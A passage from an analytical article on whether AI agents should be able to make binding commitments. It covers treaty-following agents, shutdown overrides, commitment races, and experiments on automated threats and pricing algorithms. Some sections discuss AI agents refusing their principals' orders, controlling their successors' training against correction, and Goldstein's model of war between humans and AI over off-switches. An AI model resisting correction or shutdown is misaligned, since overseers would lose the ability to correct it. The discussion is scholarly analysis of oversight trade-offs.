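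Treaty-following agents would address this by refusing to breach the treaty even if ordered to. The article calls the resulting commitment "self-executing", because the agents would apply the treaty's limits in their daily work. States might then accept agreements that they would otherwise reject for fear that inspections would expose military secrets. They would still need a way to check that the agents were treaty-following.

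### How an agent would read a treaty

The article sketches a procedure that a current type of AI, a reasoning model, could follow by writing out its thinking before it acts:

1. The agent looks for ways in which its goal, or its plan for reaching the goal, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provisions and considers the plausible readings of each.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or rulings by the treaty's tribunal.
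4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and refuses if the risk is above an acceptable level, which the treaty or the tribunal could set.

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If the acceptable risk is 10% and an agent considers 100 separate actions that each have a 9% chance of being a breach, it will refuse none of them and commit nine breaches on average. The article raises a related difficulty, which is that when several agents divide the work, each may conclude that its own part is legal, even if all of them can see that the combined result is not.

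By default, the agents would use the rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These require interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, following the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. Interpreters must also consider how the parties have since applied the treaty. A dishonest state could exploit this last requirement by flooding the internet with false records of what other states do. The article compares this tactic to the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. The parties could reduce the risk by having their agents consult only an authenticated record.

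It would be harder to make the agents impartial. A neutral judge looks for the best reading of a treaty, but a foreign ministry's lawyers often look for a defensible reading that favours their own country. Governments will probably want their agents to do some of the same. Two rivals' agents could then faithfully follow different readings of the same treaty. Minor differences may be tolerable, but a biased agent could also help its government violate the treaty and defend the violation with good legal arguments.

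The agent's written reasoning may not reveal the bias. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and what they accept as legally required. The models described the correct method for identifying it but had instead relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations. In another test, legal arguments written by AI received average to superior scores in the 2025 Jessup moot court competition, although judges found the substantive analysis weak. The article concludes that today's agents are probably too unreliable for direct use in such a system.

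Detailed definitions and a special tribunal would leave less to the agents' judgment. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases, giving the agents precedents to follow. Unlike the court in charge of a treaty AI, it would interpret the text but not operate the agents. However, its readings might drift so far from what the governments intended that some governments would withdraw.

The article leaves open how an agent should handle withdrawal from a treaty. When North Korea said in 2003 that it could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with one more day's notice, a treaty-following agent would have had to decide whether to believe its own government. An agent that accepts any claim of withdrawal gives other states little protection, but one that rejects a valid claim keeps enforcing a treaty that its government has lawfully left.

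### Whose breach it is

An agent may breach the treaty despite its design, and the other parties will then want to hold its government responsible. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in articles it adopted in 2001. Under these rules, a state's responsibility generally doesn't depend on its intentions, and it covers the conduct of the state's organs, of bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of anyone acting on its instructions or under its control.

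The Commission's commentary adds that an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some scholars think this rules out treating an AI as an agent of the state. *Treaty-Following AI* answers that the phrase requires only some human involvement, which is usually present because people deploy, configure and instruct the agents. It recommends settling the question with a clause in the treaty. Without one, a sophisticated agent might conclude that it is free to ignore the treaty because the treaty binds only states.

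The article opposes giving agents international legal personality because this would separate them from the state and weaken the commitment. A government could then argue, as Air Canada tried to with its chatbot, that the agent is a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

One test of responsibility is whether the state has "effective control". According to the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to international law on cyber operations, a state can have such control if it can order an operation to stop. The article argues that agents meet this test because they depend on the state's computing resources and the state will, or should, be able to halt them at a moment's notice. The government can therefore still switch off a treaty-following agent that refuses its orders.

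### Refusing orders while accepting shutdown

Suppose a government promises that its AI agents will not attack a rival's power grid and will transfer a tenth of the income from its AI systems to poorer countries every month. The agents refuse any order to break either promise, but an official can still switch them off. Doing so doesn't break the first promise, because the agents can't attack while they are off, but it breaks the second, because the transfers stop.

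An AI that may refuse orders but accepts shutdown can therefore support a promise to refrain from something, but it can't guarantee a promise to act. In the parts example, the AI could keep the supplier's design confidential, but a promise to pay on delivery would still need backing from a bond, a court or something else.

This limits one of the hopes for treaty-following AI. The article suggests that such agents might create "nearly irrevocable" commitments to share the future benefits of AI. But a commitment to share is a promise to act, and the article also relies on the state's ability to halt its agents, which would let the state stop sharing. The agents can still make the breach obvious. They would refuse to falsify the accounts, so the government would have to stop the transfers openly, and the recipients would soon notice. This may deter a government that cares about the reaction.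 It offers less protection against a state so far ahead in AI that it no longer needs the other countries' cooperation, which is the situation those countries have most reason to fear.

A government can sometimes turn a promise to act into a promise to refrain. It could deploy agents that do no other work each month until they have sent the transfer. If the agents bring in 100 a month and must transfer 10, switching them off saves the government 10 but costs it 100. The government can still stop a faulty agent but has little reason to stop a sound one. However, such an agent would have a lot of leverage over its government, and a faulty one might stop working because it wrongly registered a transfer as missing.

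AI companies' guidance for their models already distinguishes between declining a task and resisting correction. Anthropic lets Claude decline tasks but wants it not to resist a legitimate instruction to stop, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage that asks Claude to be open about not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector", though it need not give its reasons. A Claude-based purchasing agent could therefore refuse to leak the supplier's design, but it should not resist if Anthropic legitimately shuts it down.

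OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, relies on a chain of command to resolve conflicts. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should follow the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A supplier outside these groups has no authority in this chain. If the manufacturer orders a model to break a promise, the model needs some rule or higher instruction that requires it to refuse.

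OpenAI can also rewrite the rules, as it did on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Anthropic also expects its constitution to change in important ways. An outsider can therefore take some comfort from a model's tendency to refuse wrongdoing, but cannot treat it as a commitment. A commitment would require the developer to promise the outsider that it would keep a particular rule in place for the length of the deal.

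### Using a different AI

An AI's refusal protects the other side only if its principal can't get the job done another way. Suppose the government in the transfer example could replace its treaty-following agents with ordinary ones for 30. It would save 10 a month by ending the transfers, so it would recover the cost in three months. An official who wants to attack a power grid might need only one agent that hasn't been designed to refuse.

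The protection a treaty gives therefore depends on which agents it covers. If it covers only one ministry's agents, an official can send the forbidden work to another ministry. A treaty could cover every agent the state deploys or every agent operating from its territory, but the second option would include agents owned by private companies, which can't be parties to a treaty. The article suggests that states could regulate those companies, accept responsibility for everything their agents do, or use treaty-following agents to police the rest. A government could still run agents in a hidden data centre, or have a private company run them so that the government could deny involvement.

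Developers also replace their models frequently, so a treaty meant to last twenty years would have to cover many generations of models. The article considers requiring agents that work on a government's AI research to ensure that every later model also follows the treaty. It points out that this might mean giving the agents more access and authority than most states would accept, and that a misaligned agent could exploit these powers. An agent that controlled its successors' training would also go beyond refusing orders and prevent its principal from correcting it, contrary to the corrigibility requirements that Soares and colleagues set out.

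Joint consent may be more useful for changing an AI's treaty training than for stopping the AI. Each state could keep the power to switch off its own agents at any time and to give them any order the treaty allows. It would need the other parties' agreement only to deploy a model with different treaty training. Deadlock would be less dangerous because a faulty agent could remain off during the negotiations. The arrangement would still be hard on a state that depended on its agents and had to run its ministries without them for months.

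The article also warns that states outside such a treaty may suspect its members of using a narrow agreement to escape their other international obligations. An agent designed to follow only that treaty might carry out its terms while violating another treaty. A later government that thought the treaty was a mistake would still inherit agents that refused some of its orders. Unless it could lawfully withdraw, it would have to keep the agents, switch them off, or ask its rivals for permission to replace them.

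## The case that an AI should not be able to bind its principal

A later government that inherits AI agents built to follow a treaty is bound by a promise it never made. The last of the five answers is that AI systems should not be able to bind anyone in this way, because a principal who can always step in can also call off a threat or undo a mistake.

### Escrow for extortionists

*Multi-Agent Risks* uses ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to illustrate that commitment can serve both good and harmful ends. Suppose the files are worth 100 to the victim and the hacker demands 40. Once paid, the hacker gains nothing more by unlocking the files, so the victim may well doubt that the hacker will do it. Paying makes sense only if the victim sees more than a 40% chance of getting the files back. If most victims think the chance is lower, few will pay and hackers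 will have little reason to attack.

Now suppose the hacker's AI puts the key to the files in escrow, to be released automatically on payment. The victim can be sure of getting the files back, so the hacker can demand almost 100. A similar arrangement saved the parts order. Here the hacker makes an honest promise and keeps it, and that promise makes the extortion profitable.

Milder coercion could become routine. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes two people, Rita and Robert, who have to agree on something, such as a supplier, but have different preferences. If Rita's assistant commits her first, Robert has to accept her choice or go without. The most successful assistants would be those that commit "the fastest and the hardest", and competing products could enter an arms race. Robert may come to trust Rita less, without either of them realising that the assistant is to blame.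 This hardly matters if they are choosing a restaurant, but it would if they were politicians dividing public money between schools and social care. If Rita can override her assistant, Robert can at least ask her to reconsider.

### Committing before thinking

An agent that gains by committing first has a reason to commit before it understands the situation. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could happen among agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such agents make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and give in to credible threats when resisting would have worse consequences. An agent that keeps thinking may therefore learn that a rival has already committed, and have to adapt.

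In the game of chicken described earlier, if only one driver throws away the steering wheel, that driver gains 1 and the other loses 1. Each gets 0 if both swerve and loses 10 if they crash. Suppose each driver can either commit now, without knowing whether the other is doing the same, or wait and respond. If neither commits, both swerve. If *r* is the chance that the other driver commits now, the expected payoff is (1 − *r*) − 10*r* from committing and −*r* from waiting, so committing is better whenever *r* is below 10%. If each driver puts the chance at 5%, both throw away their wheels, and they crash and lose 10 each.

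This can happen even if the agents are not reckless. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of computing power, and the second can use at most 50. One well-known standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives them 50 each. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, or about 67 for the first AI and 33 for the second. If the first has committed to fight for 67 and the second to fight for 50, they will fight, even though both wanted only what they considered fair.

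Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI might fail to foresee this and choose a better commitment. The agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing sooner, so they may commit while they still know too little. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, argued that a superintelligent AI could escape it, but its author soon added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

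An override makes these races less dangerous. If both cars' owners can steer remotely, either can turn away and lose 1 instead of the 10 they would lose in a crash. There is also less reason to race when everyone knows the winner's commitment can be undone.

However, this works well only if both sides keep the override. If one owner gives it up and the other doesn't, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1, so choosing whether to keep an override is itself a game of chicken. *Multi-Agent Risks* warns of the incentive to give up the override, because some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene. Rivals may take advantage of a principal that keeps control of its AI for everyone's safety.

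### Mistakes at machine speed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in market value in 15 minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. According to *Multi-Agent Risks*, later studies concluded that these programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. An automatic pause in trading stopped this cycle, and the market regained most of its losses within about twenty minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

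Both repairs were possible because the exchanges had kept the power to halt trading and cancel trades. If nobody could have reversed the programs' sales, the sellers would have borne those losses. AI agents that negotiate in milliseconds could likewise make many bad agreements before anyone notices the first.

One AI's mistake can also trigger other AIs' commitments. Suppose ten allied states each have an AI that is irrevocably committed to joining any war an ally enters, and each AI has an independent 1% chance per year of mistaking an accident for an attack. The chance of at least one mistake in a year is almost 10%, and a single mistake would bring all ten states into a war. If the governments could override their AIs, the other nine could ask what had happened before joining.

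An override protects people from an AI's mistaken commitment only if someone has enough time to use it and is willing to overrule the machine. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to *Multi-Agent Risks*, the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted its judgment.

### Wars that a binding promise could prevent

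The main reply to these arguments is that the inability to commit can also cause disasters. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, there is, under broad conditions, some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Even when they know everything about each other, they may fail to agree if one of them would later have a reason to break the deal.

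Suppose two states have 100 to divide in each of two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner takes all 200, and the war costs each side 20. One state is declining and has a 70% chance of winning now, so war is worth 140 − 20 = 120 to it and 60 − 20 = 40 to its rising rival. By the second year its chance will have fallen to 20%. Fighting over the remaining 100 would then be worth 20 − 20 = 0 to it, so its rival could take all 100 without a fight.

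| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 120 | 40 |
| Peace, and the rising state can do as it likes in the second year | At most 100 | At least 100 |
| Peace, and the rising state is bound to give up 30 in the second year | 130 | 70 |

Without a binding promise, the rising state can offer at most the whole 100 in the first year. That is less than 120, so the declining state attacks. If the rising state could bind itself to hand over another 30 in the second year, both would do better than in a war. The rising state loses 30 because it can't give up its future freedom, much as the manufacturer lost a profitable order because it was free to cancel.

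Fearon argues that in this kind of war, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

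He describes two other situations in which states can't trust each other to keep a deal. In one, attacking first brings such a large advantage that neither state can credibly promise not to. In the other, the territory they are bargaining over would make its new owner stronger. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in 1939 partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Powell (2006) argues that all three situations share the same basic mechanism.

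In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's account to a possible conflict between people and AI systems that have different goals and comparable power. The AI systems might become much more powerful, perhaps in sudden jumps, so people would have trouble trusting them to keep a bargain made today. An agreement to install an off-switch has a similar problem, because accepting the switch weakens the AI and makes it less able to insist on whatever people promised in return. Among other measures, Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities, which would limit the shift in power and reduce the need to rely on promises.

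Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power enough to justify a war between nuclear states. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or defend itself perfectly against them. A state that fell behind in AI could therefore still deter an invasion. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a state might attack because it wrongly expects its rival to become unbeatable.

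States had this problem long before AI, so correctability doesn't cause it, but it does rule out one possible solution. The rising state could try to reassure its rival by deploying agents that would refuse to help it take more than 70 in the second year, but these agents offer no reassurance if the state can order them to take the rest.

### Committing to a little now and the rest later

An intermediate position is that AI systems should make some commitments early, attach conditions to them, and leave the rest until they know more. DiGiovanni (2026) sets out how this might work in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI. He models two AI agents that will bargain over a resource. Each eventually commits to a "program", a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. A program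 can take the other agent's program into account.

Before choosing a program, an agent can commit to a partial constraint, such as never accepting less than half, and keep thinking about the rest. It can also choose not to learn what the other agent has committed to. This makes it harder to pressure, because the other agent can't influence it with an early commitment it doesn't know about. But DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because the other agent might do the same.

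The agents could usefully commit early to a clause for renegotiating if their demands conflict. In the dispute over computing power, suppose a fight would leave each AI with 30 units. If both had agreed in advance to take 32 each instead of fighting, both would gain. A more generous clause could backfire. The second AI would rather accept 33 than fight and get 30, but if the clause gave each side 50, it would refuse 33 and trigger the clause. The 32-unit clause wastes 36 units unless somebody else can use them, but a fight would waste more.

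A conditional commitment can still be harmful. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. It might share equally with a firm opponent, but it would take everything from one that it knows will give in.

DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible, and leaves out the strategic choices of the AI's human developers. A correctable AI's commitments aren't fully credible, because its principal could delete the renegotiation clause just before the demands conflict. Delaying commitments suits a correctable AI, since it gives the principal time to find faults before much is at stake. But the few commitments the AI does make early would still need protection from the override, or some penalty for using it.

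### Allowing promises and barring threats

It is difficult to let AI systems make binding promises while forbidding binding threats, though that would be simpler. In the ransomware example, the escrow that releases the key carries out a promise. An escrow service could refuse to deal with hackers, but only if it knew what the key was for.

Some threats also help keep the peace. In the example of the two states, Fearon's argument implies that the declining state could avoid war by binding itself to fight in the second year unless it got a fair share. A war that year would be worth 80 − 20 = 60 to the rising state, which would therefore give up as much as 40 to avoid it. The declining state could then expect up to 140 from peace and would have no reason to attack now. A ban on threats would prevent this solution as well as extortion.

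*Multi-Agent Risks* accepts that the good uses of commitment generally can't be fully separated from the bad ones. It recommends deciding which kinds of commitment AI systems may make and in which domains, and relying more on reputation. Reputation can also make threats credible, but to earn one, an extortionist has to carry out some threats that also hurt itself and escape punishment for doing so.

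An AI that may refuse orders but always accepts shutdown could make many promises binding without doing the same for many threats. It can support a promise not to attack, as in the power grid example, but it can't guarantee a threat to attack, because its principal can switch it off before it acts. It can still support a threat to withhold something, however. If it holds the only key to a victim's files and refuses to release the key until the victim pays, switching it off leaves the files locked.

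## Does removing the override change what others do?

In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel gains nothing unless the other driver then swerves. Schelling's theory predicts that the other driver will swerve, and most arguments for and against the override assume the same. Political scientists and economists have tested whether people give way when the other side commits itself, in experiments on nuclear threats, prices and bargaining, with mixed results.

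### A nuclear threat with nobody at the button

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether a threat is more effective when a computer makes that decision.

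They ran three survey experiments in the UK and registered their hypotheses in advance. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in the UK and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, he announces that AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

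Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

| Respondents | Did the text say who would make the final decision? | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect of automation on willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes | Up 12.3 percentage points | Increased |
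| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | No | Increased | No significant effect |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No | No significant effect (about 39% in both versions) | Support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Even so, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing it. In the later studies, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might well include an override. They also showed each MP both versions, in random order, because the sample was small.

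Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In Schelling's account, the other side backs down because it believes the threat. The MPs were more willing to back down from an automated threat but did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. One suggested explanation is that they were less sure of their estimates for a computer, which nobody can reason with, and so chose the safer course. But being unsure of the odds doesn't raise the risk. An MP who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 68% faces the same 39% risk as one who is certain that it is 39%. So the explanation works only if the MPs disliked the uncertainty itself. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that MPs may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if a computer controlled the weapons.

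These studies tested automation more directly than they tested the override. None compared an automated system that Putin could stop with one that he couldn't. The closest they came was a change in wording after the first study, when the text no longer ruled out an override. The public still found the automated threat more credible. They may have been reacting to the automation itself, or they may have assumed that nobody could stop the system. The automated version also described an extra public announcement and a launch system that was already switched on, either of which could have made Putin look more determined.

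In the first study, the public also thought an automated system was over 13 percentage points more likely to launch by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line. Fear of accidents may help a threat, because it gives an opponent another reason to give way. But it would damage a promise, because a supplier who expects an unstoppable purchasing AI to make more mistakes has less reason to spend money on tooling for it.

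Surveys also measure what people say they would do, and a government in a real crisis would have to decide whether to believe that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system. They worry that its advantage in a crisis will tempt governments to build one. They also point out that the United States, China, the UK and France have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, while Russia has not.

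### Handing over the prices

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a pricing experiment in which 300 people at two German laboratories ran competing firms in pairs, with money at stake. Each pair sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who would pay at most 4 and bought from the cheaper firm. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 a round. If one firm cut its price to 3, it took every customer and earned 180, while its rival earned nothing.

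A pricing algorithm could help the firms resist this temptation. It charged 4 at first and kept doing so as long as both firms charged 4. If the rival undercut it, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then went back to 4. It had learned this strategy in simulations, and participants practised against it before playing for money.

Here, successful commitment would hurt customers. They would pay 240 a round in total if both firms charged 4, but only 60 if both charged 1.

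One hundred participants set their own prices. Another hundred could adopt a pricing algorithm at the start of each game but override any price it recommended. The last hundred could adopt the same algorithm, but had to let it set every price until the game ended. Everyone played five games and was randomly paired again for each one. After every round, there was a 95% chance that the game would continue.

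Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. On average, about 82% adopted it when they could override it and 53% when they couldn't. Both rates fell as participants gained experience.

Participants had reason to think that delegating would be profitable. Before each game, they saw average profits from an earlier experiment by Tobias Werner, who had assigned the algorithm to firms instead of letting them choose. Each firm earned 2,120 when both used the algorithm and 1,313 when neither did. When only one used it, that firm earned 1,190 and its rival earned 1,577. Given these profits, delegating was the better choice for anyone who thought their rival was more than about 18% likely to delegate too. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), prices in two-firm markets stayed level or rose as more firms used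 algorithms.

Giving people the choice produced a different result.

| Average market price | No algorithm | Algorithm with an override | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Fifth game | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Full delegation raised prices at first. By the fifth game, people without an algorithm had learned to keep prices high and were charging more than both groups that had access to one.

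### Why the algorithm's owners lost out

The average profits per round, over all five games, show what happened when one firm, both or neither adopted the algorithm.

| Who adopted the algorithm | Full delegation | With an override |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 120 each | 69 each |
| One firm | 57 for that firm, 95 for its rival | 61 for each |
| Neither firm | 50 each | 70 each |

The price stayed at 4 when both firms delegated fully, but averaged about 2.5 when both adopted the same algorithm and could override it. Each firm earned 51 less with the override, which shows how much an override can cost two parties who both want a high price. But the comparison barely tests Schelling's prediction, because neither firm had any decision left to make once both had delegated fully.

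A better test is how people behaved when their rival had delegated to the algorithm and they had not. They would have earned the most by charging 4 throughout, but only about 27% of them consistently did so. In 44 of these 127 markets, they undercut the algorithm by charging 3, charged 1 in the next round to reset it, and then undercut it again.

This cycle earns the person an average of 105 a round instead of 120, and cuts the delegating firm's profit from 120 to 15. Normann and colleagues argue that participants understood this and cared more about beating their rival than about earning the most money. In practice, delegating firms whose rivals did this earned about 21 a round, compared with 90 in the other markets where only one firm had delegated, so they had good reason not to delegate again.

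Participants couldn't see whether their rival had delegated, so they had to infer it from the prices and profits shown after each round. After each game, they estimated the chance that their rival had used the algorithm. Under full delegation, the average estimate was 81% when the rival had used it and 38% when it hadn't. With an override, the averages were much closer, at 59% and 46%. An override therefore makes a commitment harder to recognise as well as easier to break, since the prices of an algorithm whose owner keeps changing them look much like a person's.

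Participants' overrides kept prices low. When the algorithm recommended a price of 1 after a firm had deviated, participants charged more than that 32% to 43% of the time, depending on the game. The algorithm wouldn't recommend 4 again until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, so refusing to join in the punishment prolonged it. When the algorithm recommended 4, participants followed it only 50% to 79% of the time.

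Making the delegation visible might not have helped much. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, studied three-firm markets in which one firm used an algorithm that rewarded cooperation and punished its absence. Prices were significantly higher than in markets with only human players, but the firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals. Telling participants for certain that an algorithm was present did not significantly change collusion.

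Normann and colleagues cite similar evidence from real businesses, in research by Assad and others on German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins were significantly higher if both used pricing algorithms, but about the same as under human pricing if only one did.

### When one firm's commitment should be enough

In theory, a single firm could gain a great deal by committing to a pricing algorithm. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm that can reprogram its algorithm only occasionally, while the algorithm itself reacts quickly to a rival's price. The rival changes its price more slowly and cares only about its current profit.

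In their main example, production costs nothing, and each firm sells 1 − 0.75*p* + 0.5*q* units, where *p* is its own price and *q* is its rival's. The outcome depends on whether the first firm can react instantly and whether it can commit fully.

| What the first firm's algorithm provides | First firm's price | Rival's price | First firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
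| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |

In the last case, the algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the algorithm immediately switches to its most profitable response. The rival earns 0.76 by charging 2.15 and can't earn more at any other price, so it complies. In a perfect cartel, each firm would charge 2 and earn 1. The committed firm earns more than 1 without any agreement, and consumers can end up worse off than under a cartel.

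An override would prevent this. Once the rival had set its price at 2.15, the first firm would earn most by cutting its own price to about 1.38, which would raise its profit from 1.21 to 1.44 and reduce the rival's from 0.76 to 0.17. A rival that expected this would never charge 2.15. If the first firm could reprogram its algorithm in every period, its profit would be only 0.82, the amount that speed alone provides. Like the manufacturer in the parts example, it earns less because it is free to take advantage of the other side.

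Brown and MacKay model commitment as the probability, in each period, that a firm cannot change its algorithm, and even imperfect commitment can raise prices substantially. They point out that firms seldom reprogram their pricing software, so a firm may be partly committed without having promised anything. A buyer that rarely reviews its purchasing AI's instructions might be in the same position. Brown and MacKay's earlier paper, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), finds that even simple algorithms can raise prices when firms compete normally.

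Few of these models include a manager who might interfere. Normann and colleagues name Matthew Leisten's *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans* (2024) as one exception.

The behaviour in the German laboratories would also be a problem for the committed firm in Brown and MacKay's example. Its rival earns 0.76 whether it complies or charges 1.14, but charging 1.14 would cut the committed firm's profit from 1.21 to 0.82. A rival with even a slight wish to come out ahead would charge 1.14. The committed firm could make compliance more attractive by demanding less, but the undercutters in the experiment gave up 15 a round to beat an algorithm that offered them an equal share.

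### Sending someone else to bargain

Experiments with human delegates raise further doubts about how people interpret a commitment. Several use the ultimatum game, as Koçkesen and Ok's example does, in which a responder can accept or refuse a proposer's division of some money.

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, even though the delegate did not commit them to anything. An AI negotiator might likewise improve its principal's results for reasons unrelated to the override. A business that sees better deals after removing the override would need to check whether the AI was already getting them with the override in place.

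When the responder used a delegate and the proposer couldn't observe the delegation, the responder got a smaller share. The delegate seemed more willing than the responder to accept tough offers. In Koçkesen and Ok's theory of secret contracts, by contrast, hiring an agent is a sign of toughness, but outsiders can see that the principal has hired someone. A company that relies on its AI to look tough should still find out what the other side assumes about AI negotiators, because people may expect them to give in easily.

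Proposers may also lie about who is making the decision. In the 2015 study *Lying about Delegation*, responders could not check whether a proposer had really handed the decision to a third person, and a significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but claimed to have delegated it. A manufacturer could likewise falsely tell a supplier that it can no longer override its purchasing AI.

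In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), participants played the owners of two competing firms and the managers who decided how much to produce. Owners could pay a manager for profits alone or add a bonus for sales. In theory, the bonus commits a firm to producing more, its rival responds by producing less, and the firm gains. Owners rarely chose the bonus, and they were right not to, because managers didn't behave as the theory predicts when the two firms had different contracts.

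### Would a supplier respond differently?

Spite should matter less in the parts example than it did in the pricing games. An undercutter gave up 15 to cost its rival 105, whereas a supplier that turns down a reliable order gives up 30 to cost the manufacturer 30. The supplier also has no chance to make a quick profit from a manufacturer that has committed itself. If anything, the pricing experiment probably understates how well people would respond to a binding promise.

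The nuclear surveys may overstate the effect of removing the override, because fear of accidents could strengthen a threat but would weaken a promise. Even an effect as large as the 12.3 percentage points in the first survey would persuade only some suppliers to invest in tooling. A supplier that saw a 50% chance of the manufacturer honouring the order would move to about 62%, above the 57% it needs before investing, but one that started at 30% would reach only about 42% and still decline.

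The adoption rates may be the most useful evidence about AI agents, because they concern what principals want. Many participants who would have used an algorithm with an override were unwilling to use one without it, although the figures they saw suggested that full delegation would be profitable. Companies may be just as reluctant to give up control of a purchasing AI, even where suppliers would reward them for it.

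None of these experiments asked anyone to spend money in reliance on an AI's promise. A direct test could use the parts order, with participants playing suppliers who decide whether to pay for tooling after an AI places an order. The experimenters would vary whether the buyer had the power to cancel and whether the supplier knew about that power. Some suppliers would deal with a human purchasing agent under the same rules, to separate the effect of the override from that of dealing with a machine.

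## Can correcting an AI be told apart from backing out of a deal?

Suppliers in such an experiment would know whether the buyer could cancel. Outside the laboratory, a supplier whose order is cancelled also wants to know why, but usually can't find out. If everyone could see whether an override fixed a fault in the AI or just made the manufacturer money, a contract could allow fixes and forbid cancellations made only for profit. The manufacturer could then correct its AI whenever it needed to, and the supplier could still rely on the order.

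Much of the disagreement between the five positions is about whether anyone can tell correcting an AI from backing out of a deal. The sceptic assumes nobody outside the company can. People who would give the override to a court think judges can tell well enough, and people who favour bonds and exit fees want contracts that work even if nobody can.

### One cancellation, two possible reasons

An override is a correction when it responds to something wrong with the AI, such as a fault that made it order the wrong alloy. The buyer is backing out if it breaks the promise because doing so is profitable. The supplier gets the same message either way, perhaps with a line about technical problems.

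Suppose the contract lets the manufacturer cancel for free if its AI was faulty, and only the manufacturer can inspect the AI. The manufacturer can then cancel a sound order by claiming a fault, and gain 70, just as it could with no contract. The supplier foresees this and declines the order, even from honest buyers, whom the clause was meant to help.

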